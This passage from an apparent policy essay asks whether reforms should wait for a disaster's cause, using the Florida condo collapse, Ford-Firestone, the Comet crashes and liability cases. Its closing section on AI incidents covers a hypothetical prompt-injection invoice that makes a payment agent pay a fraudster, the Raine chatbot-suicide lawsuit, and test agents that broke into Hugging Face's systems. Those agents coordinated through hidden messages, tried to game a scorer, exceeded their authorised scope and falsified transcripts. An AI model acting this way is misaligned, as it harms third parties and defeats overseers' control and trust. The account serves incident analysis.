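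Inspections are useful when the cause is uncertain because an engineer can look for several problems at once. A visual inspection is likely to reveal rust stains and cracked concrete, but it may miss a slab that was designed too weak. Federal investigators have since reported serious weaknesses in the design of the pool deck. If those weaknesses turn out to have been decisive, an inspector would have needed to check the original drawings as well as the concrete.

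Inspections alone don't get a building repaired. An engineer found major structural damage at Champlain Towers South in 2018, and the owners spent much of the next three years arguing over repairs that would cost about $15 million. The duty to save for repairs is therefore at least as important as the inspections. Florida's two legislative chambers couldn't agree on a bill in their regular session, mainly because of the rules on savings. *Florida Legislature Passes Swift Safety Reform Bill During Special Session* (Manning-Hudson, 2022) describes how they then surprised observers by passing one unanimously. In 2025, after owners had complained about steep fee increases, legislators gave associations more time to complete the savings studies and let some of them pause their contributions.

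### Ford against Firestone

In some disputes each suspected party blames the other. On 9 August 2000 the tyre maker Firestone recalled 14.4 million tyres. The Congressional Research Service (2001) counted reports linking Firestone tyres to 148 deaths and more than 500 injuries. Most of the fatal crashes involved sport utility vehicles, mainly Ford Explorers. Typically the tread peeled off at speed and the vehicle rolled over.

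Ford blamed the tyres and pointed out that Explorers with Goodyear tyres had not had the same trouble. Firestone admitted problems with some tyres, but also blamed the Explorer's tendency to roll over and Ford's advice to keep tyre pressure low. Both companies could have been right, because many of the deaths might have required both a tread failure and a rollover.

Congress passed the Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act on 11 October 2000, nine weeks after the recall and less than four weeks before a national election. It ordered the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety, to strengthen tyre standards, require a warning light for low tyre pressure, and test how easily vehicles roll over. The act covered the tyre, the pressure and the vehicle, and is a real example of the package that the 85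 reformers in the invented legislature might have passed. It was possible partly because each measure was fairly cheap compared with the harm.

The TREAD Act also required makers of vehicles and tyres to report foreign recalls and to send NHTSA regular data on deaths, injuries and complaints. Ford had replaced Firestone tyres on Explorers in nine other countries without telling the regulator, and Automotive Industries notes that no law required it to. With such reports, NHTSA might have noticed the pattern earlier, whichever product was at fault.

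NHTSA did not reach its initial decision until October 2001, when, according to BTW Media, it found a safety defect in certain Firestone tyres made before May 1998. BTW Media warns against reading this as a verdict on every Firestone tyre or every Explorer crash. In 2002 NHTSA refused Firestone's request to investigate the Explorer. If Congress had waited for these decisions and then regulated only tyres, it would probably have left out the rollover tests.

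Legislators can also postpone hard choices by passing an act that leaves the details to a regulator. FindLaw's *Are Criminal Remedies the Right Way to Avoid a Repeat* reports that the act had overwhelming support in both chambers, but that consumer groups criticised it publicly and the car industry did so more quietly. NHTSA's first rule on tyre-pressure warnings let manufacturers choose a cheaper system that could miss some underinflated tyres, and a federal court struck down the rule in 2003. Public Citizen's *Government Action on Auto Safety Mandates Established in Wake of Ford-Firestone* (2004) records the consumer group's president telling Congress that NHTSA's rules fell far short of what drivers needed.

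### What else these reforms had

| Reform | Time from disaster or recall to adoption | Existing model | Who could enforce it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREAD Act | 9 weeks | Existing recall and tyre rules | NHTSA | Detailed rules still to write |
| Florida inspections | 11 months | Inspections in two counties | Local building officials | Cost to flat owners |
| Stockholm Agreement | 17 months | International stability standard | National maritime authorities | No worldwide agreement |
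| French risk law | 22 months | Plans for natural hazards | Factory inspectors and local officials | Cost of protecting existing homes |
| FAA vapour rule | 12 years | Inerting on military aircraft | FAA | Cost to airlines |

Governments adopted four of the five reforms within two years, although the Stockholm Agreement did not take effect until two and a half years after the *Estonia* sank. All five also had existing models. JD Supra's *2022 Legislature Responds to Champlain Towers South Tragedy* compares Florida's law with the inspections that Miami-Dade and Broward counties already required at 40 years, so legislators only had to extend a familiar procedure statewide and start it sooner. Jospin said the French plans would follow the model of existing plans for natural hazards. Kingdon's point that proposals often predate the disaster seems to apply here, and such proposals are less likely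 to depend on one account of what happened.

The FAA's rule on fuel-tank vapour also had a precedent. Military aircraft had used inerting for decades, but the systems were too heavy and expensive for airlines. Even a fix that works whatever the cause must be worth its price, and inerting probably wasn't until the FAA's engineers found a cheaper design.

Having an existing regulator also helped. The FAA, NHTSA and the French factory inspectorate already had staff, legal powers and lists of the companies they supervised. The negotiators of the Pandemic Agreement had no such body to build on.

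Opposition was often weak or divided when the laws passed. Ford and Firestone were accusing each other, so they could hardly take a united position in Congress. In France, the right won the 2002 elections and then passed a law that the left had promised. After West, by contrast, successive American administrations kept reversing the expensive parts of the chemical safety rule. The cheaper duty to coordinate with firefighters survived, much as the cheap measure on passengers' weights had gone ahead after Gander.

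Like the plane crashes, these five cases are a selected group, so they can't show how often a fix that doesn't depend on the cause succeeds. They do show that reform can happen without agreement on the cause, and that avoiding the dispute doesn't make anyone willing to pay for reform.

A fix adopted without an agreed cause can also leave the original fault in place. Inerting a fuel tank stops the vapour in it from exploding, but a damaged wire can still start a fire elsewhere in the aircraft, and the NTSB found that airlines and regulators had paid too little attention to the condition of old wiring. If other flats in Florida have the same design weakness as Champlain Towers South, engineers will have to look for it specifically. To do that, they need a finding on what caused the collapse, which the legislature did not need to pass its reforms.

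## Whether reform should wait until the cause is known

Florida's legislators could pass reforms without knowing why Champlain Towers South had collapsed, but engineers need to know the cause to look for the same weakness in other buildings. Early reform can therefore make sense for some measures but not others. For a specific fix, whether to wait depends mainly on how much harm is likely before investigators report and how much the wrong fix would cost.

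### The case for waiting

A government that fixes the wrong fault spends money without removing the danger. It may end up worse off, because people who believe they have solved a problem stop guarding against it and stop looking for its cause. Officials who have announced a remedy must admit a mistake before they can resume the search. Some fixes also create new dangers, as the protective sleeves in the Boeing 727's fuel tank apparently did. Deegan, in *Extreme Event Agenda Setting and Decision Making*, suggests that policies made without proper knowledge of a disaster may do more damage than they prevent.

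The history of the de Havilland Comet is the best evidence for this view. On 10 January 1954, a British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC) Comet broke up near the island of Elba about 20 minutes after leaving Rome in good weather, killing all 35 people aboard. The same aircraft had flown the world's first scheduled jet passenger service less than two years earlier.

BOAC suspended its Comet services at once. Engineers from the airline, de Havilland and the Air Registration Board, which set British airworthiness standards, then tried to think of every possible cause. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) lists the causes they considered, including vibration in the control surfaces, faults in the controls, violent gusts, fatigue in the wings, defective window panels and an engine fire, which they thought most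 likely. The engineers made many modifications to deal with these possibilities, and even guarded against a broken turbine blade, which no Comet was known to have suffered.

They did not suspect fatigue in the cabin walls. Metal fatigue is cracking caused by repeated loading, and pressurising an airliner's cabin loads its walls each time. In 1953 de Havilland had pressurised a test section of the cabin about 18,000 times before it cracked at the corner of a window. No Comet had then made more than about 800 pressurised flights, so the safety margin looked very large.

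The test was misleading. The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* explains that de Havilland had already used the same section for strength tests at up to twice the normal pressure, which had made the metal at the window corners more resistant to fatigue. The Comets that carried passengers had not been through those strength tests.

Lord Brabazon, who chaired the Air Registration Board, wrote that the modifications to the Comet would cover "every possibility that imagination has suggested". On 5 March the government's air safety advisers told the minister that nobody had found a satisfactory cause, but that engineers had done everything humanly possible. They saw no reason for special restrictions. Comets resumed passenger flights on 23 March. On 8 April another one broke up near Naples, killing all 21 people aboard.

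BOAC stopped the flights again, and this time the government withdrew the aircraft's certificate. Researchers at the Royal Aircraft Establishment in Farnborough put a whole Comet cabin in a tank and pumped water in and out of it to simulate flights. The cabin burst from the corner of a window after the equivalent of 3,060 flights, including 1,230 real ones. The two lost aircraft had made only 1,290 and 900 flights, but the court noted that the fatigue life of such structures can vary by a factor of at least nine. It concluded that fatigue had burst the cabin at Elba.

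### What waiting would have meant for the Comet

A few more months would have given the investigators much better evidence. When flights resumed in March, the Navy had recovered the engines, the centre of the wing and parts of the rear fuselage. The front of the cabin reached Farnborough on 15 April, a week after the second crash. By the end of August the Navy had raised about 70% of the aircraft, far more than anyone had expected in March. The modifications may also have made the search seem less urgent. Flight's *DH Comet Situation* (1954) reported that the original salvage operation ended the day before the Naples crash and that ships resumed it on 29 April, although the court's report describes the search as simply continuing.

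However, the mistaken modifications to the Comet helped researchers find the actual cause. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation, they turned to cabin fatigue chiefly because the two accidents looked alike and the modifications seemed to have ruled out many other causes. Without the second crash, they might have taken much longer to test a cabin in a water tank. A second crash is a terrible way to get that evidence, but the case doesn't show that a mistaken fix always ends the search for the cause.

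The Comet also gives no support to leaving the existing rules alone until the cause is known, which is what opponents of a new rule usually mean by waiting. Under that policy, BOAC would have kept flying unmodified Comets in January. Instead it grounded the fleet without knowing the cause, and the passengers who died near Naples would have been safe if the grounding had continued. The mistake was to treat a set of specific fixes as reason enough to end the grounding, which protected passengers whatever the cause was.

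Finding the cause made a proper remedy possible. Sir Arnold Hall, who ran the Farnborough establishment, told the court that the Comet needed a thicker skin and some strengthening of the fuselage and wings, according to *“Slight” Changes Needed*, a press report from November 1954. He considered these alterations slight, but in February 1955 the minister told Parliament that the original model could not return to airline use without extensive and costly changes (Hansard 1955). Comets did not carry airline passengers again until 1958, when a new version entered service.

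### The case for acting early

People remain exposed to the danger during an investigation, and nobody knows at the start how long it will take. The NTSB asked for action on fuel vapour long before it finished its report on TWA 800, and a regulator who insisted on a proven cause would still not have acted. Delay also uses up the policy window, the period after a disaster when reform is politically easier.

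Many people who favour early action appeal to the precautionary principle. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. In January 1998, 35 scientists, lawyers, officials and campaigners went further at a meeting at Wingspread in Wisconsin. They wanted precautions even where nobody had fully established cause and effect, and they wanted whoever proposes an activity to bear the burden of proof, and so to lose the argument if the facts can't be settled.

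The Rio version is modest. It rules out using uncertainty alone as a reason to do nothing, but a legislator who accepts it must still work out which measures are cost-effective. The Wingspread version gives more guidance but is more open to the main objection to the principle, that people can also demand precaution against the proposed reform. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that such choices carry risks on every side. If so, a principle that forbids anything that might do serious harm would forbid both the activity and its regulation.

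Searching for unknown animal viruses might help to prevent a pandemic or might start one, so both supporters and critics of the search can claim to be the cautious side.

One reply is to limit the principle to cases where it favours one side. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed in 2006 that people should guard against the worst outcome when they can't assign reliable probabilities to the possibilities, care little about what they would gain by taking the risk, and have alternatives that could end in something unacceptable. Grounding the Comet roughly fits these conditions, because travellers could manage with slower aircraft for some months, while another crash would be intolerable. The search for viruses doesn't fit, because the worst outcome is much the same either way, so the two sides still have to argue about probabilities.

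Another reply is to take the cheap precautions now and leave the expensive ones until there is better evidence. In 1989 the engineer Granger Morgan proposed this policy, under the name "prudent avoidance", for exposure to the magnetic fields around power lines, whose effect on health was uncertain. Aviation regulators have mostly done the same after crashes with disputed causes. The policy is sensible when the expensive precautions can wait, but the principle alone isn't enough to determine whether they can.

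### When waiting is cheaper

Rough estimates of the risk and the costs can help in deciding whether to wait. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disaster has two possible causes, which are equally likely. Each has its own fix, which costs 60 and does nothing if the other cause is the real one. A repeat of the disaster would cost 1,000. Investigators will establish the cause in two years.

The government could wait and then adopt the right fix, adopt one fix now and add the other later if the first turns out to be wrong, or adopt both now. At a yearly risk of 10%, waiting brings an expected loss of 200 over the two years, plus 60 for the right fix. Adopting one fix costs 60 immediately. Because there is an even chance that this fix is the wrong one, half of the expected loss of 200 and half the price of the other fix must be added.

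| Yearly risk of a repetition | Wait, then adopt the right fix | Adopt one fix, correct later | Adopt both now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 + 60 = 80 | 60 + 10 + 30 = 100 | 120 |
| 3% | 60 + 60 = 120 | 60 + 30 + 30 = 120 | 120 |
| 10% | 200 + 60 = 260 | 60 + 100 + 30 = 190 | 120 |

If the two accounts of the cause are equally likely, waiting is cheapest when the loss expected during the inquiry is smaller than the price of one fix, and adopting both fixes is cheapest when that loss is larger. Trying one fix first has an expected cost halfway between those two options, so it is never cheaper than both. But if the government is 80% sure of one account, adopting the fix for that account first has an expected cost of 84 at a yearly risk of 3%, and it is the cheapest option for any yearly risk between 0.75% and 12%.

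The calculation depends on several generous assumptions: that the two accounts cover every possibility, that each fix works perfectly and immediately, that the inquiry reaches the right answer on time, and that the government then acts on it. It also assumes that nobody minds one loss of 1,000 more than a thousand losses of 1.

The engineers who modified the Comet had left the real cause off their list. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a third cause, and the two known accounts are equally likely. At a yearly risk of 10%, adopting both fixes now costs 172, still much less than the 260 for waiting. At 3%, adopting both costs 144, and waiting is cheaper at 120. These figures assume that the inquiry continues after the government adopts the fixes. If it stops, the expected loss at the 10% risk is another 20 a year until somebody reopens the question.

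The case for waiting is weaker if the inquiry might fail. If it has an even chance of finding nothing, and the government would then adopt both fixes anyway, waiting costs 110 at a yearly risk of 1%, only slightly less than the 120 for acting at once. The break-even risk falls from 3% to 1.5%. If the inquiry were certain to fail, the government would still pay for both fixes, after two more years of danger.

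Fading attention can matter more. Suppose investigators always find the answer, but there is an even chance that legislators will have lost interest by then and will leave the danger in place for another ten years. At a yearly risk of 3%, the expected loss from waiting doubles from 120 to 240. Officials who are confident they can act later, as aviation regulators often are, can therefore wait longer than a senator who has only one chance to pass a bill.

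### Acting before the final report

Under ICAO's Annex 13, air accident investigators must recommend urgent preventive action at any stage of an inquiry, even before they know the cause. *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010) imposes the same duty and provides that a recommendation never creates a presumption of blame or liability. A manufacturer can therefore accept an interim recommendation without conceding that its product caused the crash. Under the regulation, recipients have 90 days to report what they are doing in response or explain why they are doing nothing. The investigators then have 60 days to state whether they find the answer adequate.

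The evidence for an interim recommendation also concerns a safety issue, which may not be the cause of the accident. *What is a Safety Recommendation*, by British air-accident investigators, describes a committee that asks whether the evidence supports the safety issue the investigators have identified. A badly worn part can be a safety issue whether or not it caused the accident.

Other rules reduce the harm that a slow inquiry can do. IFALPA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026) explains that if the investigating country can't publish its final report within a year, it must release a statement on each anniversary of the accident, describing its progress and any safety issues. If it publishes neither the report nor a statement promptly, another country taking part in the investigation may ask permission to publish the safety issues itself. The investigating country can refuse, but if it doesn't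 reply within 30 days, the other country may publish them after coordinating with the other participants.

Investigators can only recommend changes, but a regulator can ground the aircraft during the inquiry, which stops the danger from any cause that lies in the aircraft. In the invented example, a halt that removed all the risk would be cheaper than waiting if it cost less per year than the expected harm, and cheaper than adopting both fixes if it cost less than 30 a year. Grounding every airliner of one model is expensive, so regulators tend to do it only when they fear another crash soon.

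A suspension also needs a sensible condition for ending it. In March 1954 the Comet's advisers relied on how hard the engineers had tried, which could not show whether the aircraft was safe. The FAA did better with the 737 MAX. It kept the plane grounded until Boeing had changed a system known to be capable of pushing the nose down.

An expiry date can make a doubtful rule easier to accept. A legislator who thinks the charger probably didn't start the warehouse fire may still vote for a charger standard that lapses after three years unless the legislature renews it. Expiry saves little when most of the money is spent at the start, as with a redesigned valve. It suits inspections, staffing and reporting, which cost money every year. If each of the two fixes in the example cost 15 a year instead of 60 at the start, the government could run both during the inquiry for a total of 60, then drop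 the useless one.

If a rule expires on a fixed date, opponents can wait for that date instead of arguing against the rule. Parts of the American pandemic preparedness law lapsed in 2023, although the law was still needed. Investigators also miss deadlines, so the rule may expire before anyone knows whether it was needed. It is safer to keep the rule in force until some months after the final report. A review date is weaker than an expiry date but harder to exploit. The European air-accident regulation had to be reviewed by December 2014 but had no expiry date, and it is still in force.

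### Courts that shift the burden of proof

Courts face a similar problem after an accident, but they can't postpone the decision indefinitely. Normally the injured person has to prove that the defendant caused the injury, and loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), a Supreme Court of California case, that rule would have let two careless people escape liability.

In November 1945, two quail hunters fired at a bird that had flown between them and a third hunter, who was uphill in plain view about 75 yards away. One pellet hit him in the eye and another in the lip. Nobody could tell whose gun had fired the pellet that damaged his eye, so the chance that each man was responsible was about 50%, too low for ordinary proof. The judges held both men liable for the whole injury unless one could clear himself. They reasoned that both had been negligent towards the victim,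 who would have no remedy if each could escape liability by blaming the other. They added that defendants are usually better able to produce evidence of who did what.

In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California considered a much larger group of suspects. Doctors had prescribed DES, a synthetic oestrogen, to pregnant women to prevent miscarriages. Judith Sindell alleged that the drug had given her a tumour and that it caused cancer in the daughters of women who took it, after a delay of at least 10 or 12 years. By then it was usually impossible to find out which of about 200 companies had made the pills a particular woman took. Only five companies were involved in the appeal, and the judges agreed with them that the rule for the hunters didn't fit, because the company that had made the pills might not be in court.

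By four votes to three, the court created a new rule. If a plaintiff sues companies that together sold a substantial share of the drug, each company must pay a part of the damages that matches its share of the market, unless it proves that it couldn't have made the pills in question. (The European Union has since adopted presumptions to help people injured by defective products, including AI systems.)

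The objection to both decisions is that someone may have to pay for an injury they didn't cause. Only one of the hunters fired the pellet that hit the man's eye, so the other paid for someone else's shot. The drug companies argued that with 200 possible manufacturers, there was no rational basis for inferring that any one of them had harmed Sindell. If a court may skip the question of who caused the injury, a rich defendant has reason to worry that it will have to pay just because it has the money.

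The judges in the hunting case answered that somebody has to bear the loss, and if the two men who fired carelessly don't, the man who was shot will. The ordinary rule would also make a careless hunter safer from a lawsuit with another careless hunter beside him than he would be alone, and a company could profit from selling a dangerous product that was indistinguishable from its rivals'.

Another answer is to make each company pay in proportion to its market share. Suppose that DES injured 1,000 women, each of whom lost $100, and that one company made 20% of the drug. That company probably injured about 200 of the women and did about $20,000 worth of damage. If it pays each of the 1,000 women $20, it pays roughly the amount of damage it did, though most of the money goes to women whom other companies probably injured. Under the ordinary rule, it would have paid nothing to any woman who couldn't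 identify the manufacturer. This answer works only when there are many cases and reasonably accurate sales figures, so it doesn't help the hunter who missed.

Shifting the burden of proof can also bring out evidence. One of the companies that Sindell sued got out of the case by proving that it had not made DES until after she was born. It would have had no reason to look for that proof if the burden had stayed on her.

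A government can apply the same idea to safety rules by requiring a manufacturer to show that a product is safe before selling it, or before selling it again, as happens when a regulator grounds an aircraft. The fairness objection is weaker here because the manufacturer loses permission to do something in future, rather than paying for an injury that someone else may have caused. But the hunters had already been found negligent, whereas the manufacturer of a grounded aircraft may have done nothing wrong.

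The burden of proof can also be impossible to meet. No manufacturer could prove that a fuel tank would never contain a spark, and a regulator who demanded that proof would in effect be banning the aircraft. Manufacturers need to know what evidence would be enough. From July 1956, British rules required fatigue tests on a complete cabin that had not already been used for strength tests. Any manufacturer could meet that requirement, but officials could set it only because they had found out what was wrong with the test on the Comet.

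## AI incidents: the model, the deployer or the user

The judges in the hunting case knew that one of two careless men had fired the pellet. An accident involving artificial intelligence (AI) usually has more suspects, and each did something different. A developer trains the model, a deployer puts it into service, and a user gives it instructions. Other firms may supply software, data or a place to test the model. Each party can often point to something another party did, without which the harm would not have happened, and several can be right at once.

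### One payment and five explanations

Suppose a building company uses an AI agent, a model that can operate software by itself, to pay its bills. A fraudster emails an invoice containing a hidden instruction for any AI reading it to treat the bill as approved, and the agent sends him €40,000. The company had let the agent make payments of any size and had switched off a filter that looks for hidden instructions, because the filter slowed the work. A clerk had told the agent to clear the backlog without asking questions.

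| Explanation | What went wrong | Fix it implies | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The model obeyed text in an invoice as if the clerk had written it | Train and test models to ignore such text | Developer |
| Deployment settings | The agent could pay any amount | A payment limit | Deployer |
| Missing safeguard | The filter was off | A compulsory filter | Deployer |
| Instructions | The clerk told the agent not to ask | Staff training | User and employer |
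| Third party | The fraudster planted the hidden line | Prosecution, email screening | Police, email provider |

In 2025 researchers at the security company Aim Labs showed that an email containing hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI office assistant, give away a user's private information.

A payment limit would have reduced the loss whichever explanation people preferred, and it costs almost nothing. But it protects only one company against one kind of mistake, and another deployer may be using the same model to read hospital records. Retraining the model would help every deployer, though only the developer can do it, and the developer will want proof that the model was at fault.

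### Rerunning an accident

Investigators can often make an AI agent repeat its mistake, which they can't do with a plane crash. To do that they need the exact version of the model, its settings, its instructions and every document it read. Those records usually belong to different firms, none of which has to show them to the others. The developer may have updated the model since the incident, and the deployer may have deleted its logs. An investigator's first job is therefore to get everyone involved to preserve their records.

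The next step is to rerun the case many times, because a language model's output is partly random. The same agent may pay an invoice in one run and refuse to pay it in the next. If it wrongly pays in 2% of runs, an investigator who tries 50 times has a 36% chance of never seeing the mistake. It takes about 150 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

The investigator can then change one element at a time. Suppose the results look like this.

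| Version of the case | Runs in which the agent pays the fraudster, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Everything as it was on Friday | 40 |
| No hidden line in the invoice | 0 |
| Payment limit of €5,000 | 0 |
| Filter switched on | 2 |
| Clerk doesn't forbid questions | 8 |
| Developer's newer model | 10 |

These results are useful for choosing a fix, but they don't show how to divide the blame. Removing the hidden line prevents 100% of the bad payments, the payment limit 100%, the filter 95%, the change of instruction 80% and the newer model 75%. These figures add up to 450% because the changes would have prevented many of the same payments. A court that wants shares of blame adding up to 100% needs another method, perhaps asking who fell furthest short of what they should have done.

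The results also make the but-for test harder to apply. Under the same conditions as on Friday, the agent refused to pay in 160 of 200 runs. An investigator can say that a different instruction would have made payment much less likely, but not that it would certainly have prevented the payment on Friday.

Researchers have tried to automate the search for the agent that caused a failure when several AI agents work together. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Shaokun Zhang and colleagues collected records of failed tasks from 127 such systems and had people mark the agent and the step responsible for each failure. The best automated method picked the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2%. Newer models may do better, but an investigator would still want people to check the answer.

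### A third of the fault for Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in the Florida Keys using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. He bent down to look for his phone. The car ran through a junction at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 33% of the fault on Tesla and the rest on McGee. According to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. More than four-fifths of what Tesla was ordered to pay was therefore punishment for its conduct, not compensation based on its share of the fault.

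Tesla has appealed. Angulo and the estate of Benavides argue that Tesla misled McGee about how safe Autopilot was and that defects in the car led to the crash (Curley (2026), in *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Tesla's reply, as of 9 November 2026, was that McGee's recklessness caused the crash, not a defect (Curley (2026), in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The company has stressed that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed.

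The two accounts can overlap, since a driver may be reckless partly because he trusts the car too much. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for the failure of an automated system they had little control over. McGee had more control, since he could have looked at the road. But if Tesla's design or advertising encouraged him not to, the company can't blame the crash entirely on his inattention.

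The plaintiffs and Tesla also disputed the crash data. The *Washington Post* reported in August 2025 that the plaintiffs had hired a specialist to recover the data from the car's computer after Tesla said it couldn't find them. Tesla denied hiding anything. Most people injured by an automated system could not afford such a specialist.

Three state attorneys general want the appeal court to throw out the verdict against Tesla or at least cut the punitive damages to about $129 million, three times the compensation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups argued that the verdict could stifle innovation (Kang (2026), in *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers answered that liability gives companies a reason to build safer products (Curley (2026), in *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). The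 court will decide whether Tesla pays, but not where drivers may use Autopilot or how closely the car must monitor them.

### What OpenAI means by misuse

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later told it about his suicidal thoughts. He died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) summarises their complaint. They allege that OpenAI designed the product defectively and failed to warn users, and that the chatbot made their son dependent on it and then encouraged him. They also claim that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that the conversations continued.

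OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Thubron, in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, quotes the company's reply that his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of the product caused or contributed to the harm, "in whole or in part". The company noted that its terms forbid users to ask for advice about suicide. PolitiFact's *Chatbots’ ‘friend’-like qualities draw scrutiny* also reports OpenAI's argument that he had shown risk factors long before he used ChatGPT. The family's lawyer answered that Adam had used the chatbot in the very way OpenAI had programmed it to act.

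The word "misuse" makes a claim about both cause and responsibility. A user's messages are always among the causes of what a chatbot writes, so saying that he contributed proves little. Whether his messages excuse the company depends on what it could have foreseen and stopped. If the figures for flagged messages are right, they weaken any claim that the company could not have foreseen what happened.

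The argument about earlier risk factors is stronger because it bears on whether he would have lived without the chatbot. A person at high risk may still die because of something a chatbot tells him, but his parents will find it harder to prove. Experts could rerun the conversations to measure how often the model gives similar answers, but they can't test what effect months of reading the original answers had on him. Outsiders can't check much of this because the full logs that OpenAI gave the court are under seal. OpenAI says the parents quoted the logs selectively.

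Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, a late-2026 overview of the lawsuits, still presents the two accounts as rival allegations. By June 2026 OpenAI faced at least 18 related suits in a coordinated California proceeding, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*, and Florida had become the first state to sue it. OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with users under 18, Thubron reports, but did not concede that the chatbot had caused a death.

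### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and use weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off safeguards it uses for customers, to see what the models could do without them. It had meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet.

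METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened next. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared software store, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They had been looking for ways to get a passing score on tasks that were often impossible.

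OpenAI published its own explanation on the same day, 26 August. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and OpenAI's longer technical report name several contributing factors.

| Factor | OpenAI's evidence | Fix it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Cheating and unauthorised messages became more common during a training run that fed into the main model | Reward models for stopping safely, not just for finishing |
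| Test tasks | 93% of the tasks that agents discussed were among the 198, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved | Remove broken tasks, or let agents report them |
| Missing safeguards | In a later test, attacks on infrastructure became over 100 times rarer with the software and standing instructions that customers get | Use those safeguards in internal tests |
| Isolation | Agents found unknown weaknesses in another company's software | Separate test systems more strictly |
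| Response | On 27 June staff traced an alert to agents using an improvised message board, and advised that the run need not stop | Clear rules on who must stop a run |
| Third parties | Hugging Face users had left passwords and similar credentials exposed online | Better protection of credentials |

Few people dispute these factors, but accounts differ in which they stress. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the breach was as much a failure of alignment (making a model behave as its developer intends) as of security. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) focuses on the company's response, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) does much the same. Similarly, after the doorbell footage turned up in the warehouse dispute, everyone accepted the facts but still named different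 causes.

The figures on unsolved tasks are good evidence that these tasks contributed to the attack. If 93% of the tasks discussed came from the 198 unsolved ones and 7% from the 700 others, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. But the tasks alone don't explain the attack, because some agents read the messages and refused to take part.

OpenAI's evidence on safeguards is less clear. Its comparison changed both the software around the model and the standing instructions, so it can't show which of them helped. The company also says its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But it improved that monitoring using hindsight from the incident, so the July version might have done worse. An alert is also useful only if somebody acts on it, and staff had already received one on 27 June, two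 weeks before the break-in.

### Where METR and OpenAI differ

OpenAI describes the agents' search for solutions online as a primary driver of the incident. METR thinks the agents were mostly trying to understand the automatic scorer. Within hours they had worked out the answers. They then wrote in their reasoning that the scorer would reject an answer obtained by cheating, and spent days looking for a way around a check that OpenAI had never installed. OpenAI also reports this, so the two accounts differ mainly in emphasis.

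The agents' motive could still affect the choice of fix. If agents attack other companies to steal answers, testers can keep the answers somewhere safer. That wouldn't stop agents that already have the answers and are trying to fool the scorer. To prevent that, the developer needs a model that will fail a test rather than cheat. METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The AI classified about 60 as motivated mainly by the scorer and about 30 as wanting solutions or other agents' records, but METR did not have time to check the classifications closely.

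METR examined between 10 and 30 transcripts for whether agents considered the attack part of their task, and found that they often described it as outside their task. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. METR found no agent that had concluded that the attack was within its task, which makes unclear instructions a weak explanation. This contradicts an early suggestion by Fortune (2026), published in July, that the models might not have considered their work cheating. Across all the transcripts, a handful of agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

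METR could not check everything that matters to the dispute. OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered and could redact what METR published. METR could not question the main model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident. The first two sets of transcripts, about 285 in all, contained only about 30% of the relevant activity, but METR got a nearly complete set of about 1,300 on its third visit. Agents had falsified small parts of more than 7% of the transcripts. There was so much text that METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read it, although agents running on that model had joined the attack.

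METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. Independent investigators have confirmed much of what the agents did and wrote, but the evidence for blaming training or missing safeguards still comes from OpenAI. METR's team spent six days as guests and did not have the control over evidence that air accident investigators have when they take custody of wreckage.

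### A badly set-up test and a model that went too far

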